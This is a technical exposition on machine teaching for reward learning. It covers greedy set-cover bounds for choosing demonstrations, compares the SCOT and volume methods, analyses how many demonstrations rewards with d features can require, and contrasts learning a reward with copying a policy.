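Johnson showed in *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Problems* (1974) that the greedy method's worst-case ratio for set cover grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem size, and Lovász published a closely related bound in 1975. In *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem* (1979), Chvátal extended the result to subsets with different weights, which a teacher can use to represent the expense or danger of each demonstration. At each step, the teacher picks the demonstration with the lowest weight per newly covered constraint, and the total weight is at most H(q) times the minimum.

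The 63% guarantee implies the ln n guarantee. If k demonstrations can cover all n constraints, every k greedy picks cover more than 63% of the constraints still uncovered. Fewer than n/e are left after k picks, fewer than n/e² after 2k picks, and so on. After k ln n picks, rounded up, less than one constraint is left, which means none. The bound for covering every constraint is therefore a factor of ln n rather than a constant.

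### Correcting the two published ratios

Read literally, a ratio of 1 − 1/e would mean that SCOT uses fewer demonstrations than the minimum, which is impossible. Inverting the ratio doesn't give a correct bound either, because SCOT can use more than 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the minimum.

No constant bounds the ratio of the greedy count to the minimum in general. In one example, two demonstrations cover 15 of 30 constraints each, with no overlap. Four others cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 constraints, also without overlapping one another, and each takes half its constraints from each of the first two. The greedy rule picks the 16 first, because 16 is more than 15. The first two demonstrations would then add only seven constraints each, so it picks the 8. They would next add three each, so it picks the 4, and finally the 2. It uses four demonstrations when two are enough. Extending the pattern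 to 62 constraints raises the greedy count to five while the minimum stays at two, and further extensions keep raising it.

In their proof, Brown and Niekum only cite the submodularity of set cover. A function is submodular if adding an item later never helps more than adding it earlier, which is true of the number of constraints covered. Submodularity gives 1 − 1/e when the number of demonstrations is fixed, but it gives the logarithmic bound for the problem that SCOT solves.

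*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* uses the right theorem but takes the approximation ratio to be the logarithm of the largest subset's size. A single state covers at most |A| − 1 extreme rays, so the ratio should be the harmonic number H(|A| − 1).

| Actions | ln(\|A\| − 1) | H(\|A\| − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 11 | 2.30 | 2.93 |

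With two actions, the published ratio would limit the teacher to zero demonstrations. The corrected ratio is 1, which fits because the minimum in that case equals the number of extreme rays. With five actions, the published ratio of 1.39 would mean that greedy selection never uses three demonstrations when two are enough, but it does so in the six-constraint example.

Greedy selection can also miss the minimum with three actions, where a matching algorithm finds it exactly. If three states cover {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, they tie for first choice. A greedy teacher that starts with {2, 3} needs both of the others, so it uses three states instead of two. That ratio equals the limit of H(2) = 1.5.

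The paper also tested greedy selection on the polygon tower at 12 sizes from n = 3 to n = 44, and the method found the exact minimum every time. It was bound to, because each state that the teacher can leave out divides a larger one that covers the same rays and more, so the greedy rule picks only the states that the teacher has to show anyway. The tests confirm that the code works, but they give little evidence of how well greedy selection does on problems where the teacher has a real choice of states.

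### Could another fast algorithm do better?

Feige proved that, for set cover in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − ε) ln n for any fixed ε above zero, where n is the number of elements, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that reaching such a ratio is NP-hard, so the limit holds as long as P ≠ NP. Feige also showed that, when the goal is to cover as many elements as possible with a given number of subsets, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the maximum unless P = NP. Greedy selection therefore has close to the best possible guarantee for both problems.

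These limits also apply to teaching, even with only three features, because the hardness proof turns every cover into a teaching set of the same size.

The number of actions has to grow, though, because a single state must be able to cover many extreme rays. If the agent has four actions and demonstrations are single state-action pairs, greedy selection uses at most 1.83 times as many demonstrations as the minimum cover, however many states and features there are. If demonstrations are whole runs, no constant bound holds even with two actions, because a longer run can cover more constraints.

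A slower algorithm can guarantee a better ratio. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Dinur and Steurer show that achieving a ratio of (1 − α) ln n takes time of about 2 to the power n^Θ(α), where Θ(α) means a constant multiple of α. Even a modest improvement in the guaranteed ratio therefore takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

### Checking a particular answer

H(q) is a worst-case bound, and the teacher can often get a better one for a particular problem from the charges in the proof. Let c be the largest total charge on the constraints that any single available demonstration covers. The charges on all the constraints sum to the number of greedy picks. The smallest cover includes every constraint, and each of its demonstrations covers constraints with a total charge of at most c, so the minimum is at least the number of greedy picks divided by c.

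In the six-constraint example, the totals are 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5 for {1, 2, 3}, the same for {4, 5, 6}, and 1 for {1, 2, 4, 5}. So c = 1.5, and the minimum is at least 3/1.5 = 2 demonstrations. The teacher can calculate this bound without searching for a set of two.

The teacher can also check whether later picks have made an earlier one unnecessary. Here, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} together cover everything in {1, 2, 4, 5}, so the teacher can drop the first pick and is left with the minimum. This check doesn't help in the 30-constraint example, where no two of the four greedy picks share a constraint, so the teacher can't drop any of them.

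### The volume method

Cakmak and Lopes had proposed a greedy method in 2012 that measures how much of the space of possible weights is still consistent with the demonstrations, rather than counting constraints. It assumes that every weight lies between −M and M for some bound M, and draws many random weight vectors from that range. It estimates the learner's uncertainty as the share of these vectors that satisfy all the half-space constraints so far. At each step, the method tries a run from every possible starting state and adds the run that lowers this share the most. It stops when the share falls below a threshold that the user sets.

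In the running grid example, with both weights between −1 and 1, the method picks the run from the top right, as SCOT does, which leaves 4.9% of the possible weights. It then stops if the threshold is 6%, but it never stops if the threshold is 4%, because the remaining 4.9% is the behavioral equivalence class and no demonstration can remove any of it. Brown and Niekum point out that the user would have to tune the threshold for every environment, and that a small remaining volume doesn't guarantee a small loss. In their tests, they stopped the method when no demonstration reduced the estimated volume any further.

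Cakmak and Lopes prove that their method achieves at least 1 − 1/e times the best possible value of G, which they define as minus the share of weights that remains. Under that definition, if the best set of demonstrations leaves 5% of the weights, its G is −0.05, and the theorem would require the greedy set to leave at most 3.2%, less than the best set leaves. The theorem makes sense if G is the share of weights *removed*. The method then solves the fixed-number problem, with wrong weights in place of constraints, and removes at least 63% as much volume as the best set of the same size.

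Even with that guarantee, the greedy set could leave much more volume than the best set. If the best set removes 95% of the weights, the greedy set is only guaranteed to remove 60%, so it could leave eight times as much. The guarantee also assumes that the method finds the best demonstration at each step. Cakmak and Lopes say that it may not do so if the teacher's policy is random, because it then has to sample possible runs.

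### The 2012 tests

Cakmak and Lopes tested their method on four navigation tasks, using two maps with three features each. The agent had to reach a single goal in two of the tasks and could choose between two goals in the others. They compared their method with demonstrations from random starting states. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy in both cases, so only the starting states differed.

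Random starts needed about 16 times as many demonstrations as the volume method to bring the learner to a similar level in the single-goal tasks, and about 8 times as many in the others. In each single-goal task, the volume method selected only one demonstration, which started at a point where two routes were almost equally good. Few other starting points on these maps have two routes so close in quality.

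They also asked 80 people to choose starting points for the same tasks. Half of them got a short explanation of what makes a path informative, with advice to look for places where the alternatives are also good options. Of the 40 people with the explanation, 17 chose an optimal set, compared with 5 of the 40 without it. People can evidently pick up part of the idea without doing any geometry.

These results show that the choice of demonstrations matters a great deal on such maps, but not how close the method comes to the minimum on harder problems. Volume is easy to estimate with only three features.

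### SCOT against the volume method

In 2019, Brown and Niekum made a harder comparison on 20 random 9×9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, the discount factor was 0.95, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. Each method chose its demonstrations, and a learner then inferred the most likely reward from them and planned with it. The figures are averages over the 20 grids.

| Method | Pairs chosen | Wrong actions | Loss | Time to choose |
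|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.67% | 0.001 | 1 second |
| SCOT, keeping redundant constraints | 66.74 | 0.62% | 0.001 | 12 seconds |
| volume method, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 seconds |
| volume method, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 19.6% | 1.076 | 1,621 seconds |
| volume method, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 seconds |
| random choice | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 seconds |

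With SCOT's demonstrations, the learner was wrong in about half a cell per 81-cell grid on average. With ten million samples, the volume method took nearly three hours, and the learner was wrong in about 15 cells.

Brown and Niekum conclude that the volume method underestimates how many demonstrations are necessary. SCOT can exceed the minimum, so the volume method's lower count does not prove this by itself. But because the agent has four actions, SCOT uses at most 1.83 times as many pairs as the minimum cover. SCOT averaged 17.16 pairs, so the minimum cover averages at least 9.4, which is more than the volume method's 8.45. The volume method must therefore have left constraints uncovered in at least some grids, which is consistent with the wrong actions. The experiment puts only a loose bound on how close SCOT came to the minimum, which could average from about 9 to 17 pairs.

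### Why the volume method stopped too soon

One of the two reasons Brown and Niekum give is that showing two tied actions in the same state reduces the volume to zero, although many different rewards may still fit. The method even tends to select such demonstrations, since nothing else reduces the volume as much as showing the second of two tied actions.

The other reason is that random samples measure small regions poorly in many dimensions. If the remaining weights make up one part in 100 million of the total, ten million samples will usually contain none of them. Once the demonstrations rule out every sampled weight, further demonstrations appear to add nothing, and the method stops.

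The second problem was probably the larger one in these grids. If ties had stopped the method, it would have stopped at the same point however many samples it used, but it chose one or two more pairs for each tenfold increase in samples. At that rate, it would need something like 10¹² samples to match SCOT's 17 pairs. Ties that stop the method should also be less common than they look. Two routes through cells with the same features in the same order are equally good under every reward, so demonstrating both gives a zero vector and no equation. A tie can stop the method only when the routes have different feature counts but exactly equal values, which would be a coincidence with arbitrary weights.

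Brown and Niekum found a similar result in a second experiment, which used 6×6 grids with varying numbers of features. They gave the teacher a deterministic policy so that it would never show two actions in one state. SCOT chose more demonstrations as the number of features rose. The volume method took nearly a thousand times as long, but its count leveled off and then fell slightly, and it was consistently too low with ten or more features.

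### Random choice did surprisingly well

The random row comes from drawing 20 state-action pairs from the optimal policy. Because some draws repeat, 20 draws from 81 cells give about 17.8 different cells on average, which would account for the 17.70 in the table. So random choice happened to use almost the same number of pairs as SCOT.

Random pairs left the learner wrong in about eight cells per grid, but the average loss was only 0.015. The mistakes were probably in cells where two actions were nearly equal in value, so the wrong choice lost little value. On average, random pairs would have met a tolerance of ε = 0.02. Choosing pairs carefully made a clear difference only if the teacher wanted every action to be right.

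This seems to conflict with the 2012 tests, where random starts needed 8 or 16 times as many demonstrations. The difference is probably due to the environments. The 2012 maps have large areas of uniform terrain, and the learner can infer little about the reward from a run through them. In the random grids, neighboring cells usually have different features, so the learner can infer something from almost every choice.

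The volume method's loss of 0.555 was 37 times that of random choice, but the volume method used only half as many pairs. Brown and Niekum did not report how well random choice or SCOT does with eight pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the volume method stops too soon, but not that it chooses poorly for the number of pairs it uses.

### When volume is the better measure

SCOT counts all constraints as equally important. This does no harm if the teacher covers them all, because the learner ends up with the same set of weights regardless of the order. But if the teacher has to stop early, some constraints matter much more than others.

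An example with three features, four actions and two states shows how much this can matter. The true weights are (0, 0, 1), and each constraint vector has the form (cos θ, sin θ, 0.2). State a gives the vectors with θ at 80, 90 and 100 degrees. State b gives those at 0 and 180 degrees, one of them twice because each state has three rejected actions. All five distinct vectors are extreme rays, so a complete teaching set needs both states.

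| Demonstration | Constraints covered | Share of directions left | Chance that a random remaining reward is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 3 | 44.6% | 8% |
| b only | 2 | 6.3% | 59% |
| both | 5 | 3.7% | 100% |

SCOT would show state a first because it covers three constraints, but those three point in almost the same direction, so they rule out nearly the same weights. The volume method would show state b first, because its two constraints point in nearly opposite directions and together limit the magnitude of the first weight to at most a fifth of the third. If the teacher has time for only one demonstration and the learner picks at random from the rewards that fit, state b is a far better choice.

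Volume is a reasonable criterion when the budget is small, the teacher has no ties, and there are few enough features to estimate volume reliably. Even then it is only a proxy for the loss, since a small region can contain a reward that leads to a large loss. A teacher who doesn't know how many demonstrations the learner will watch could use SCOT to choose a complete set, then show the demonstrations that remove the most volume first.

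## How many demonstrations can a reward with d features require?

When a reward has three or more features, the number of features, d, sets no upper limit on how many demonstrations are required to teach it to a learner that keeps every reward consistent with the demonstrations. Some other learners need only about d demonstrations, or fewer, to learn the d numbers that make up the reward.

### Bounds from counting constraints

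Suppose the teacher's action is strictly the best one in every state, so that the behavioral equivalence class has an interior. Let m be the number of constraints left after deleting the redundant ones, and let q be the most of these that any single demonstration covers. Then

⌈m/q⌉ ≤ size of the smallest teaching set ≤ the smaller of m and the number of states,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The lower bound holds because k demonstrations cover at most kq constraints. The upper bound holds because the teacher can always pick one demonstration for each constraint, or simply demonstrate every state.

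The number of features d limits the rank r of the constraint vectors, which is the number of dimensions they span. Every deleted vector is a combination of the ones that remain, so the m remaining vectors span the same r dimensions. Spanning r dimensions takes at least r vectors, so m ≥ r, and the teacher needs at least ⌈r/q⌉ demonstrations. This argument doesn't give an upper bound.

The rank can be smaller than d. In a continuing task where every state has exactly one of the d features, the feature counts for any action add up to 1/(1 − γ). The entries of each constraint vector then add up to zero, so the vectors span at most d − 1 dimensions. The missing dimension corresponds to adding a constant to every reward, which can't be inferred from behavior in such a task.

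In the grid example, m and r are both 2. The run from the top right covers both constraints, so q is also 2. The bounds put the minimum at one or two runs, and this run alone is enough.

The rank bound is much weaker in the random 9×9 grids that Brown and Niekum used. With eight features and at most three constraints per state-action pair, it guarantees only that the teacher needs at least three pairs, while SCOT chose about 17 on average. Each pair SCOT chooses covers at least one new constraint, so these grids had an average of at least about 17 non-redundant constraints, more than twice the number of features.

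### Three features can require any number of demonstrations

With two features, m is at most 2 because a cross-section of the cone of constraint vectors is a line segment, and each of its two ends lies on an extreme ray. A third feature can make the cross-section a polygon with any number of corners, each on its own extreme ray. The only general limit on m is then the number of rejected actions across all states, |S|(|A| − 1).

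Even with three features and two actions per state, a teacher may have to demonstrate every state. Suppose there are n states, and state k supplies only the vector (k, k², 1) from the hardness proof. None of the n resulting constraints is redundant, so the teacher has to demonstrate all n states.

In the polygon tower from *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, a demonstration can cover many constraints, but the teacher still needs more and more of them as the tower grows. The states run from 2 to n, and each has n + 1 actions. In state s, the constraint vector for rejected action a is

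s × (cos(360°a/s), sin(360°a/s), 1), for a = 1, …, n.

The factor s changes only each vector's length. Scaled to height 1, all the vectors lie on one circle, with those from state s at multiples of 360/s degrees. No point on a circle is an average of other points on it, so every distinct direction is an extreme ray.

The smallest teaching set consists of the states above n/2, each of which covers a ray that no other state covers. With n = 6, those are states 4, 5 and 6.

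If the teacher skips state 5 in that tower, the learner may infer the weights (−0.309, −0.951, 0.99), which fit the teacher's choice in every other state. In state 5, these weights score the teacher's action at 4.95 and a rejected action at 5.

State n covers n rays, the most of any state, so q = n. The number of rays grows roughly with the square of n:

| n | Extreme rays (m) | Lower bound ⌈m/n⌉ | Smallest teaching set | Upper bound (all states) |
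|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 46 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 24 | 180 | 8 | 12 | 23 |
| 44 | 604 | 14 | 22 | 43 |

All of these towers have three features. The paper is about a learner that copies a policy, but the figures also apply to a reward learner if every episode ends after one action.

Most of these demonstrations rule out very little, though. With n = 44 and the weights scaled so that the third equals 1, a single demonstration in state 44 leaves a 44-sided region that fits tightly around a circle of radius 1. Every reward inside the circle leads to the teacher's policy, and the circle takes up more than 99.8% of the region. A learner that picks a point in the region at random will therefore almost certainly get the policy right after one demonstration. The teacher needs the other 21 only because a version-space learner might use any reward consistent with the demonstrations,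 including one between the circle and the region's sides.

### The same features, from 11 demonstrations to 1,024

The number of demonstrations can also vary enormously between rewards that share the same features and environment. Results on an older problem, teaching threshold rules, show by how much. A threshold rule takes n yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 or 0, and answers yes if

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > t.

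The learner knows that the answer comes from a rule of this kind, but not which one. S.-T. Hu showed in 1965 that teaching any such rule takes at least n + 1 examples. Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Brightwell proved in *On specifying Boolean functions by labelled examples* (1995) that n + 1 examples are enough for some rules.

Hu's bound also follows from m ≥ r. The unknowns are the n weights and the threshold t, and each labeled example gives one linear inequality on them. The examples span all n + 1 dimensions, so r = n + 1. Each example covers at most one constraint, so q = 1 and the minimum is exactly m. No two examples give the same constraint, so the teacher has no choice about which ones to use. *On Exact Specification by Examples* (Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues, 1992) likewise proved that each threshold rule has exactly one smallest teaching set.

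To turn this into a reward problem, suppose an agent sees an item with ten yes-or-no properties and either accepts or rejects it. Accepting gives a reward of w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ − t, rejecting gives 0, and the episode ends. The reward has 11 features, one for each property and a constant one for t. There are 1,024 possible items, so there are 1,024 states. If all ten weights equal 1, the number of demonstrations depends on t as follows:

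| The teacher accepts items with | t | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| all ten properties | 9.5 | 11 |
| at least nine | 8.5 | 55 |
| at least eight | 7.5 | 165 |
| at least five | 4.5 | 462 |
| (accepts nothing) | 10.5 | 1,024 |

In the first row, the teacher accepts the item with all ten properties and rejects each of the ten items that lack exactly one. In the second, the teacher must accept all ten items with nine properties and reject all 45 items with eight. The 462 in the fourth row is the most demonstrations any rule can need if it uses all ten properties and an extra property never counts against an item.

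A teacher who accepts nothing has to demonstrate every state. For any single item, some threshold rule accepts only that item, so after 1,023 rejections the learner could still believe that the last one is acceptable. The empty set was the hardest concept to teach in the one-point sets example for the same reason.

Irrelevant features greatly increase the number of demonstrations needed here. Suppose the teacher accepts any item with the first nine properties and ignores the tenth. If there were only nine properties, this rule would take ten demonstrations. With the tenth present, the teacher must show each one twice, once with the tenth property and once without. Otherwise the learner could give the tenth property a small positive or negative weight, just enough to change the decision in the version it hasn't seen. The total of 20 matches a bound in *On Boolean threshold functions with minimum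 specification number* (Lozin, Zamaraev and colleagues, 2022), which says that a rule that ignores at least one of its n inputs needs at least 2n examples. Each further irrelevant property doubles the number again. The rule that accepts nothing ignores all ten properties, and doubling a single example ten times gives 1,024.

The rules that Shawe-Taylor and colleagues proved need only n + 1 examples are nested rules that use every input. Someone applying a nested rule can check one input at a time, and each input either settles the answer or passes the decision to the next. They conjectured that no other rules were this easy to teach. Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2017), in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*, found counterexamples for every n from 4 up. With n = 4, one of them answers yes if

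3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ ≥ 5.

No single property settles the answer, so the rule isn't nested, but five examples are enough to teach it. They come from a set of seven: three "yes" cases that would become "no" if any one of their properties were removed, and four "no" cases that would become "yes" if any other property were added. The remaining two are redundant because their answers follow from the five. For instance, suppose the learner knows that properties 1 and 2 together are enough for a "yes", but 2 and 3 are not, and neither are 1 and 4. In symbols, w₁ + w₂ > t, w₂ + w₃ ≤ t and w₁ + w₄ ≤ t. Adding the last two inequalities and subtracting the first gives w₃ + w₄ < t, so the learner can infer that properties 3 and 4 together are not enough.

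A small number of features does limit the number of examples if the inputs lie on a regular grid. *On the number of irreducible points in polyhedra* (2013) lets each input take k whole-number values instead of two. For a fixed number of inputs n, the hardest rule needs at most a constant times (log k)^(n−2) examples. With two inputs, this bound is a constant, however large k is. The paper illustrates this with the rule 5x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 103, where both inputs run from 0 to 19. The teacher needs four of the 400 possible examples: (17, 2) and (8, 7), where the weighted sum is exactly 103, and (19, 1) and (1, 11), where it is 104.

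Two inputs and a threshold make three unknowns, as in the polygon tower. The tower's vectors can point in any direction around the circle, but the grid fixes which vectors are available.

### Learners that settle on one answer

All these counts are for a learner that might use any reward consistent with the demonstrations. Most practical algorithms return one answer, and a teacher who knows how the algorithm picks it can choose demonstrations accordingly. Liu and Zhu worked out the teaching dimension for three standard algorithms that learn a vector of weights w by minimizing the error on the examples plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector. An offset is an extra constant that the learner fits without a penalty.

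| Learner | Exact weights w*, no offset | Exact weights and offset | Decision boundary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ridge regression | 1 | 2 | does not apply |
| support vector machine | ⌈λ‖w*‖²⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ | 1, or 2 with an offset |
| logistic regression | ⌈λ‖w*‖²/0.2785⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/0.557⌉ | 1, or 2 with an offset |

The target weights are not zero. The formulas for a support vector machine or logistic regression with an offset may be one too high, because Liu and Zhu's lower bound is sometimes one less than the size of the teaching set they construct.

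None of these numbers depends on d, and ridge regression shows why. It predicts a number from an input x by computing w · x. The teacher can teach it the weights w* with a single example, the input x = w* with the output y = λ + ‖w*‖². If w* = (−1, −4) and λ = 1, the teacher gives the input (−1, −4) with the output 18.

Any component of the learner's weights perpendicular to x would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the learner sets it to zero. Its weights are then c × (−1, −4) for some number c. It picks c to minimize ½(17c − 18)² + ½ × 17c², which gives c = 1. The teacher thus sets the direction of the weights with the input and their length with the output. The same method works with a thousand features, because a single input then contains a thousand numbers and the teacher can choose all of them.

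Repeating an example can help teach a support vector machine, although a version-space learner would learn nothing from the second copy. An example stops influencing the support vector machine once the example's score is high enough, which limits how far each copy can pull the weights away from zero. For the same target, the teacher needs 17 copies when λ = 1 and two when λ = 0.1.

The last column shows the case most like teaching a reward, because doubling the weights doesn't move the decision boundary, just as doubling a reward doesn't change the optimal behavior. The teacher can therefore aim for a very short weight vector that points in the right direction, which takes only one example when there is no offset.

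A teacher who demonstrates behavior can't invent inputs, because the environment determines which states and actions exist. Liu and Zhu don't study teachers who must choose from a fixed pool. With this restriction, the number of examples needed can depend on d. If every available input has only one non-zero feature, the teacher needs a separate example for each non-zero weight, because ridge regression leaves a weight at zero if its feature never appears.

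A learner that picks a single weight vector can need far fewer demonstrations than a version-space learner, even in a fixed environment. Suppose the learner scales every constraint vector to length 1 and picks the weights that satisfy the constraints by the widest margin. In the polygon tower, each state's constraint vectors are evenly spaced around the direction (0, 0, 1). After a demonstration in any one state, this learner therefore picks (0, 0, 1), which gives the right action everywhere. With n = 44, it needs one demonstration, while a version-space learner needs 22.

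The tower is an unusually good case because it is symmetric. In the running grid, a run from the bottom right leaves the constraints w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0, where w₀ is the white weight and w₁ the grey one. The widest-margin learner picks weights proportional to (−1, −2.41). Its grey penalty is therefore 2.41 times the white one, slightly below the 2.539 needed to avoid the shortcut, so the teacher still has to use the run from the top right.

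### Why one run can be enough with continuous actions

An agent's choice from a short list of actions gives only inequalities on the reward weights. If the agent can adjust its action continuously, an optimal choice gives equations, which narrow down the weights much faster.

Suppose a driver picks a speed u. The first feature is −(u − 30)², which rewards staying close to a speed of 30, and the second is −u², which stands for fuel use. If the best speed isn't at the edge of the allowed range, then a small change in either direction can't improve the reward, so its derivative is zero:

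2w₁(30 − u) − 2w₂u = 0.

A driver who chooses 20 therefore reveals that w₂/w₁ = 10/20 = 0.5. If the only options were 10, 20 and 30, the same choice would show only that the ratio is between 0.2 and 1. With every whole number available, the range would shrink to between 0.46 and 0.54. As the options get closer together, the inequalities from slightly faster and slightly slower speeds narrow the range toward a single value.

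With d features, d − 1 independent equations determine the weights up to scale. One long run can supply them all, because every step gives at least one more equation.

*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) shows that part of a run can be enough to infer the cost weights. Inverse optimal control is the engineering name for inferring the costs that an observed motion minimizes. At an optimum, small changes to the controls can't reduce the total cost. This condition gives equations that are linear in the weights but also contain unknowns called costates, which measure how a small change in the state at each moment would affect the cost from then on.

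Jin and colleagues eliminate every costate except the one just after the observed stretch, which stands in for the future that the learner hasn't seen. The unknowns are then the d weights and one number for each state variable. Each observed step gives one equation for each control input. Since the overall scale doesn't matter, the learner needs at least

⌈(d + number of state variables − 1) / number of control inputs⌉

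steps. They collect the equations in a "recovery matrix". If its rank equals the number of unknowns minus one, the weights are unique up to scale. The learner can check this after each new step and stop observing once it holds.

The test case has three features, two state variables and one control input, so the formula gives a minimum of four steps. In a simulated run of 100 steps, the method found the right weights after observing around 20 steps, and the starting point made little difference. Methods that ignore the unseen future needed 25 steps when observation began at the start of the run and 60 when it began at the third step. When it began at step 6 or later, they gave wrong weights until the observation reached the end of the run.

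Four equations are enough only if they are independent. The system in this test changed quickly over about the first ten steps and then settled, so later steps revealed much less. A system that stays at rest throughout satisfies the equations but provides no useful information about the weights. A teacher who wants a short demonstration should therefore start the system well away from rest.

The teacher may need only one run however large d is, but the minimum number of steps grows in proportion to d. With one control input, an irrelevant feature raises that minimum by one step because it adds one unknown, whereas in the accept-or-reject example it doubled the number of demonstrations.

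Longer runs don't help if two features are interchangeable. If the driver's reward also had a feature for engine noise, and noise, like fuel use, rose with the square of speed, we couldn't tell from any choice of speed which of the two the driver cares about. Jin and colleagues prove that the recovery matrix never reaches the required rank when a second set of weights explains the whole run.

A choice also gives no equation when it is at the limit of what the agent is allowed to do. A driver who goes at 20 because the speed limit is 20 might have preferred to go faster, so the choice shows only that w₂/w₁ is at most 0.5, which is again a half-space constraint.

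## Why can a reward take fewer demonstrations than a policy, and when does it not?

A learner can also copy the teacher's policy without inferring the reward behind it. The simplest such learner stores one action per state, like a lookup table, so it has no action for a state until the teacher demonstrates one there. A learner that infers the reward can plan what to do in states the teacher never demonstrated.

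In an n × n grid with one terminal cell and two features, white and grey, the teacher makes n² − 1 decisions, one in each non-terminal cell. A lookup-table learner has to see them all. With two reward weights there are at most two non-redundant constraints, however large the grid is, so a reward learner needs at most two demonstrations. A lookup-table learner needs 80 on a 9×9 grid and 9,999 on a 100×100 grid.

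This comparison holds only if the reward learner has an accurate model of how the moves work, uses the teacher's features and discount factor, plans correctly, and avoids weights that make actions tie. Its two demonstrations must also be complete runs, because an isolated step doesn't show what the teacher would have done next. The policy it learns is as good as the teacher's but may not be the same, since the learner may take either of two routes that pass through the same colors in the same order.

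The gap is smaller if the lookup-table learner gets complete runs too. If the teacher always moves left along the row and then up the first column, n runs, one starting at the right end of each row, show every decision. In the 2×3 grid example, the lookup-table learner needs five state-action pairs or two runs, and the reward learner needs two pairs or one run.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, draw the same contrast for a maze. A learner can learn the reward by seeing that some paths to the goal are better than anything else, but to learn the policy it has to find the best direction in every cell. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests choosing whichever of the two is the most "parsimonious description" of the behavior.

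### Policies can have few parameters too

A reward that takes fewer demonstrations than a lookup-table policy isn't evidence that rewards are easier to teach than policies in general, because the table stores each state's action separately. A policy that uses the same weights in every state can also take fewer demonstrations than a table. In the diamond game, the right pick is the rightmost of the diamonds with the most edges. A lookup-table learner would have to see all 15,624 boards, while the linear policy learner in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* needs only two. That learner never plans ahead, so the whole reduction comes from using the same two weights on every board.

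Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners*, report a similar reduction in demonstrations for a programming exercise. The learner has to steer a turtle to a goal by writing the shortest program it can, using blocks that turn the turtle, move it one cell, or move it several cells at once. A 5×5 maze has 2,400 starting boards (25 × 24 positions for turtle and goal, times four directions). Five demonstrations were enough, one for each kind of block. The features describe the goal's direction relative to the way the turtle faces and how far ahead it is, so their designer had already done much of the route planning.

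The number of parameters also matters when nobody selects the demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a learner that gets n runs from a teacher who acts partly at random. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the mismatch between the learner's runs and the teacher's shrinks in proportion to d/n. They note that copying a policy with d features achieves the same rate if those features can express what the teacher does. In both cases, ten features take about five times as many runs as two for the same accuracy. They conclude that learning a reward is better when the reward has few features and the policy is hard to write down, and that copying is better in the opposite case.

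Any set of policies can be rewritten as a set of rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do this by making each action's reward proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the policy. A partly random agent that plans with this reward follows the original policy, so learning the reward first gains nothing. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for language models that learn from people's preferences between two answers. If the possible rewards correspond one to one with the possible policies, training a reward model first gives the same result as training the policy directly.

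In their experiments on summarizing text, however, learning a reward model first worked better, even though both methods used the same preferences and starting model. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost equally good summaries. Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write, so the training finds a simple reward and then considers only the policies that suit it. The evidence fits this explanation, but it applies only indirectly to teaching by demonstration, because these models learned from comparisons.

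### What planning adds

In the running grid, colors are good features for the reward but useless for a policy. All four moves from the bottom right cell end in a white cell, including those that hit a wall and leave the agent where it is. A policy learner that scores moves by the color of the next cell therefore can't tell these from moves that make progress.

It would succeed if its features were the feature counts μ^π(s, a). It would then have to satisfy the same inequalities as in the half-space formula, and a single pair, "down" in the top right cell, would teach it the whole policy. But someone would first have to calculate those counts from the transition model and the teacher's policy. A reward learner starts with the colors and calculates the long-run consequences itself.

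Planning saves demonstrations even when states share no features. Suppose each of the grid's six cells has its own reward weight, and the teacher shows the run from the top right. Each step shows that the next cell on the run is worth at least as much as the cells the teacher could have moved to instead. Together, the four steps rank the cells by value:

terminal ≥ bottom left ≥ bottom middle ≥ bottom right ≥ grey and top right.

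The learner has never seen the teacher act in the grey cell. But it knows that "left" leads from there to the terminal cell, the top-ranked cell, so it can work out the right move. A lookup-table learner needs a second run to learn that move.

The difference is small, though. Knowing how the grid works lets the reward learner use four state-action pairs instead of the policy learner's five when every cell has its own weight. Sharing a weight among cells of the same color reduces this to two.

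Planning also lets one choice settle many others. In the top right cell, the teacher takes two extra steps to avoid grey, which shows that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white. Suppose a larger map has a similar shortcut, with the grey cell next to the terminal one, but avoiding it takes ten extra steps. With γ = 0.9, a teacher who still goes around shows that the ratio is at least

1 + γ² + γ³ + … + γ¹¹ ≈ 6.28.

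If white cells have a negative reward, the learner can infer from this one choice that it should avoid a single grey cell anywhere on the map where the detour adds ten steps or fewer. A lookup-table learner would learn only what to do in one cell from the same choice.

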